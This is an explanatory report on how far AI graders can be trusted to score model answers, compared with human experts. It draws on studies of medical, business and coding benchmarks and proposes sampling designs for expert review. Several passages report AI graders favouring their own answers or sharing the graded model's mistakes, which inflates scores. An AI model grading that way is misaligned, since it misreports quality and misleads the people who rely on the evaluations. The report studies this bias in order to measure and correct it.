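An AI grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose 70% of physicians would pass a certain kind of reply and 30% would fail it. Two physicians chosen at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A grader that always passes such replies would agree with a random physician 70% of the time, because it always takes the majority view. If the 30% are right, perhaps because only they have read a recent drug warning, the grader is wrong about every such reply.

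Two graders that match physicians about equally well can also give very different scores. *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade a model that OpenAI had already scored with GPT-4.1. Gemma's score was 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hardest part, but 6.4 points lower on the part whose criteria physicians had agreed on. The two teams ran the model separately, which may explain some of the difference, but scores from different graders are still hardly comparable.

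The most labor-intensive check on an AI grader comes from *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026). Forty-seven professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work in Europe. Two experts graded each answer from six models with a five-part rubric and a checklist, which took more than 4,000 hours in total. The researchers then had DeepSeek v4-Pro, which was not one of the six, do the same grading.

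| Model | Rubric score (1–5), experts | Rubric score, AI grader | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

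The AI grader ranked the models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences. On the rubric, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.82 points with the AI grader and 1.10 with the experts. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the AI grader overrates strong models and underrates weak ones, which is true on the rubric. On the checklist, it graded all six models more strictly than the experts did.

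When ranking the answers to a question, the AI grader agreed with an individual expert more than two experts agreed with each other. For rankings based on the rubric, Kendall's tau, the share of pairs placed in the same order minus the share placed in the opposite order, was 0.48 between the AI grader and an expert and 0.35 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact of the AI grader's wider spread of scores. But tau depends only on order, so a wider spread can't raise it, except perhaps by breaking ties. A more likely reason is that each expert's verdicts include some personal noise, and a comparison between two experts contains twice as much of it.

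All the authors work for Sovrano AI, the company behind the benchmark, and its 4,000 hours of expert grading are worth more if AI can't replace them. They also tested only one AI grader. Their data suggest that this grader would be good enough to choose between models but would overstate the gap between them.

### Graders that share the model's mistakes

An AI grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark that mistake as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random.

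Suppose a model answers 60% of such questions correctly, and its grader can correctly answer those and another 20%. Both get the remaining 20% wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those remaining questions, the grader marks those answers correct and scores the model at 72%, 12 points too high. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation for models weaker than the grader, especially when both came from the same company.

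Computer programs provide a cleaner test of AI graders, because running the code shows whether each verdict is right. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 177 programming problems and then predict which of 5,685 tests each solution would pass. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the solution itself as when an unrelated model had.

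GPT-5's mistakes may simply be harder to spot than other models'. When Pombal and colleagues compared solutions of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands and zero in the easiest. GPT-5 was an extreme case, whereas the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8. On HealthBench, where there is no program to run, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five AI graders did, after adjusting for its general strictness.

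The problem persists in newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own nearly three places higher. The answers were anonymous, and adding the models' names or removing the rubric made little difference, so models probably favour answers that match their own style or their own ideas about what makes a good answer. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows yet whose rankings were closer to expert opinion. OpenAI's two models favoured their own answers the most, and a review the paper cites found that OpenAI's models were the most common graders in medical benchmarking.

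Using a grader from another company avoids self-preference but not shared mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so when one is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 8%.

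A wider panel of AI graders helps a little. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a five-model panel reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five much weaker ones, which doubled the effective panel size from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so the extra independence did not make up for the weaker members.

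Sending difficult cases to a second AI grader also has limited benefit. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 5,003 verdicts with human labels. Other AI graders repeated 96% of the wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these graders saved money but was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single grader. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric didn't mention, in which case a better rubric would help more than another grader.

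### Getting more from each expert hour

Experts may not need to grade every sentence of an answer. For *CQA-EVAL* (earlier called LongQAEval), Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) paid six physicians to grade 300 answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and, for others, rated up to six randomly chosen sentences each. Ratings based on only three of those sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on all six, and took about half the time.

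Part of that correlation is automatic, because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, the correlation would be √(3/6), or 0.71. The time saving is measured against grading six sentences, which took 460 seconds per answer. Rating a whole answer took 239 seconds, about as long as grading three sentences would.

Grading answers sentence by sentence instead of whole improved agreement on correctness, with kappa rising from 0.74 to about 0.9. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, since a sentence may make sense only as part of the whole answer. The method also raised the correctness score of physicians' own answers, which were shorter than the models', from 0.78 to 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders reading whole answers had confused length with quality.

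Sampling sentences works for comparing the average quality of two models, but it can't show that a particular answer is safe. If an eight-sentence answer contains one dangerous sentence, a grader who reads three sentences at random will miss it 62.5% of the time.

There is less evidence for other ways to use experts better. HealthBench physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when a conversation left out relevant facts, but that doesn't show that adding the facts would reduce disagreement. GDPval had a second professional confirm that each task included enough context to complete, and graders later rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. GDPval didn't compare these with unchecked tasks.

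The breast specialists who met to discuss difficult slides agreed much more afterwards, though nobody could tell whether they had become more accurate. Goldfarb and colleagues did not test whether having experts label separately first gives better labels than open discussion.

Adjudication saves money because a third expert can't change the majority once two have given the same pass-or-fail verdict. If two experts agree on 80% of answers and a third grades only the rest, the organiser pays for 2.2 gradings per answer instead of 3. The majority verdicts stay the same only if the third expert doesn't know what the first two decided. A senior expert who reads both arguments and decides may do better than a majority, but then the answer key depends on one person.

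Reporting disagreement between experts instead of averaging it away is mostly a proposal. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to label ambiguous cases as ambiguous, but for now they reduce every case to a single verdict. Arnal and colleagues used a simpler method that any organiser could copy, recalculating their results with only the ten strictest experts and then only the ten most lenient. The order of the models hardly changed, except that the strict group couldn't separate the top two. For weapons tests, Anthropic already charts each expert's rating.

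Benchmark organisers have used public error reporting, but no comparison shows how well it works. Humanity's Last Exam paid people to report errors until March 2025, and reviewers later disputed roughly 15% of its answers. With rolling repair, reporting would stay open and the organisers would publish numbered corrections. They would need to keep every model's answers and regrade them after each correction. Otherwise, a newer model might score higher only because it took a corrected test. The method also requires public questions, which can leak into training data.

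### Replacing opinions with outcomes

Some work, such as forecasting, can be scored against what actually happens, so nobody has to assess the reasoning behind it. If a model gives an event an 80% chance, researchers can score the forecast by squaring the difference between 0.8 and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast scores 0.04 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, and lower is better.

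Writing clear questions takes little effort, but an organiser needs many of them to tell two good forecasters apart. Suppose two models' average scores differ by 0.02, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. The organiser would need about 800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in averages. If the questions take a year to resolve, the result will come too late for most decisions about the models, since Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about two months.

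Another outcome is whether people use the work. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption and usage "lagging indicators" and note that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy. Usage also depends on price, regulation and habit, so a worse model may be more popular.

A trial could give faster results. An organiser could randomly assign 220 real jobs to a model or a professional and record whether customers accept the work and still use it a few months later. At GDPval's average of seven hours per job and $100 an hour, the professionals' half would cost $77,000, compared with $66,000 for three experts to grade one model. Customers can also accept work with hidden faults, and waiting for the outcome is unacceptable for weapons advice.

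### Dividing the work between AI and experts

It is sensible to have several AI graders mark everything and send experts the cases where they disagree, but experts then never see the mistakes that all the graders share. Kohli tested nine AI graders on 1,000 short language tasks, and they were unanimous on 319. Judged against the majority of 100 crowd workers, they were wrong on 29 of those. Experts who reviewed only the other 681 would have had a chance to correct about 250 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, but only by reading two-thirds of the set. Stronger graders disagree less often, which leaves experts less to read, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be unanimous.

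Experts therefore also need to grade a random sample of all the answers. Suppose three AI graders mark 2,000 answers as pass or fail and disagree on 200. Experts grade those 200 and a random sample of 300 from the full set. About 30 of the 300 will be among the disputed answers, so the sample adds about 270 answers on which the AI graders agreed.

| Group | Answers | Graded by experts | AI majority verdicts overturned | Estimated errors in the group |
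|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI graders disagree | 200 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 80 |
| AI graders agree | 1,800 | 270 | 27 (10%) | 180 |
| All answers | 2,000 | 470 | – | 260 (13%) |

An organiser can't work out the 13% error rate from the disputed cases alone. Applying those cases' error rate to the whole set would give 40%, and assuming that unanimous verdicts are always right would give 4%. More than two-thirds of the errors are in the group where the AI graders agreed. Only 270 answers in that group were checked, so the true number of errors there, estimated at 180, could be anywhere from about 120 to 250.

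Expert review also changes the model's score. Suppose the AI majority passed 1,460 answers, or 73%, of which 1,350 were unanimous. On the disputed cases, experts turn 50 passes into failures and 30 failures into passes, which lowers the score only to 72%. In the random sample of 270 unanimous answers, they overturn 24 passes and 3 failures, a net loss of 21 passes. The same rate across all 1,800 unanimous answers would remove another 140 passes and lower the score to 65%, give or take about 3 points.

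Grading the disputed cases is still worthwhile if individual verdicts matter, because an hour spent on them uncovers four times as many errors. At an hour per answer and $100 an hour, the plan costs $47,000, compared with $200,000 for one expert to grade everything. The result estimates how the experts would have graded all 2,000 answers, so it still includes any mistakes they share.

The random sample can also help adjust a safety limit for the AI grader's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of correctly labelled answers to estimate how often an AI grader catches real failures and how often it flags good answers. Suppose the grader catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of good answers, and the rules allow a model to fail 5% of the time. The grader would flag 0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 13.5%, of answers from a model exactly at that limit, so the limit on flagged answers should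 be 13.5%. Disputed cases would give misleading estimates of the grader's error rates because they are unusually hard to grade. But if only 5% of answers are failures, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, too few to tell reliably whether the grader catches 80% of failures or 60%.

A sample of one model's answers may also be a poor guide to how accurately an AI grader scores another's, particularly if the second model comes from the grader's own developer. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each combination of grader and model against known answers. For five models, the experts would need to grade five random samples, which would raise the cost to about $235,000.
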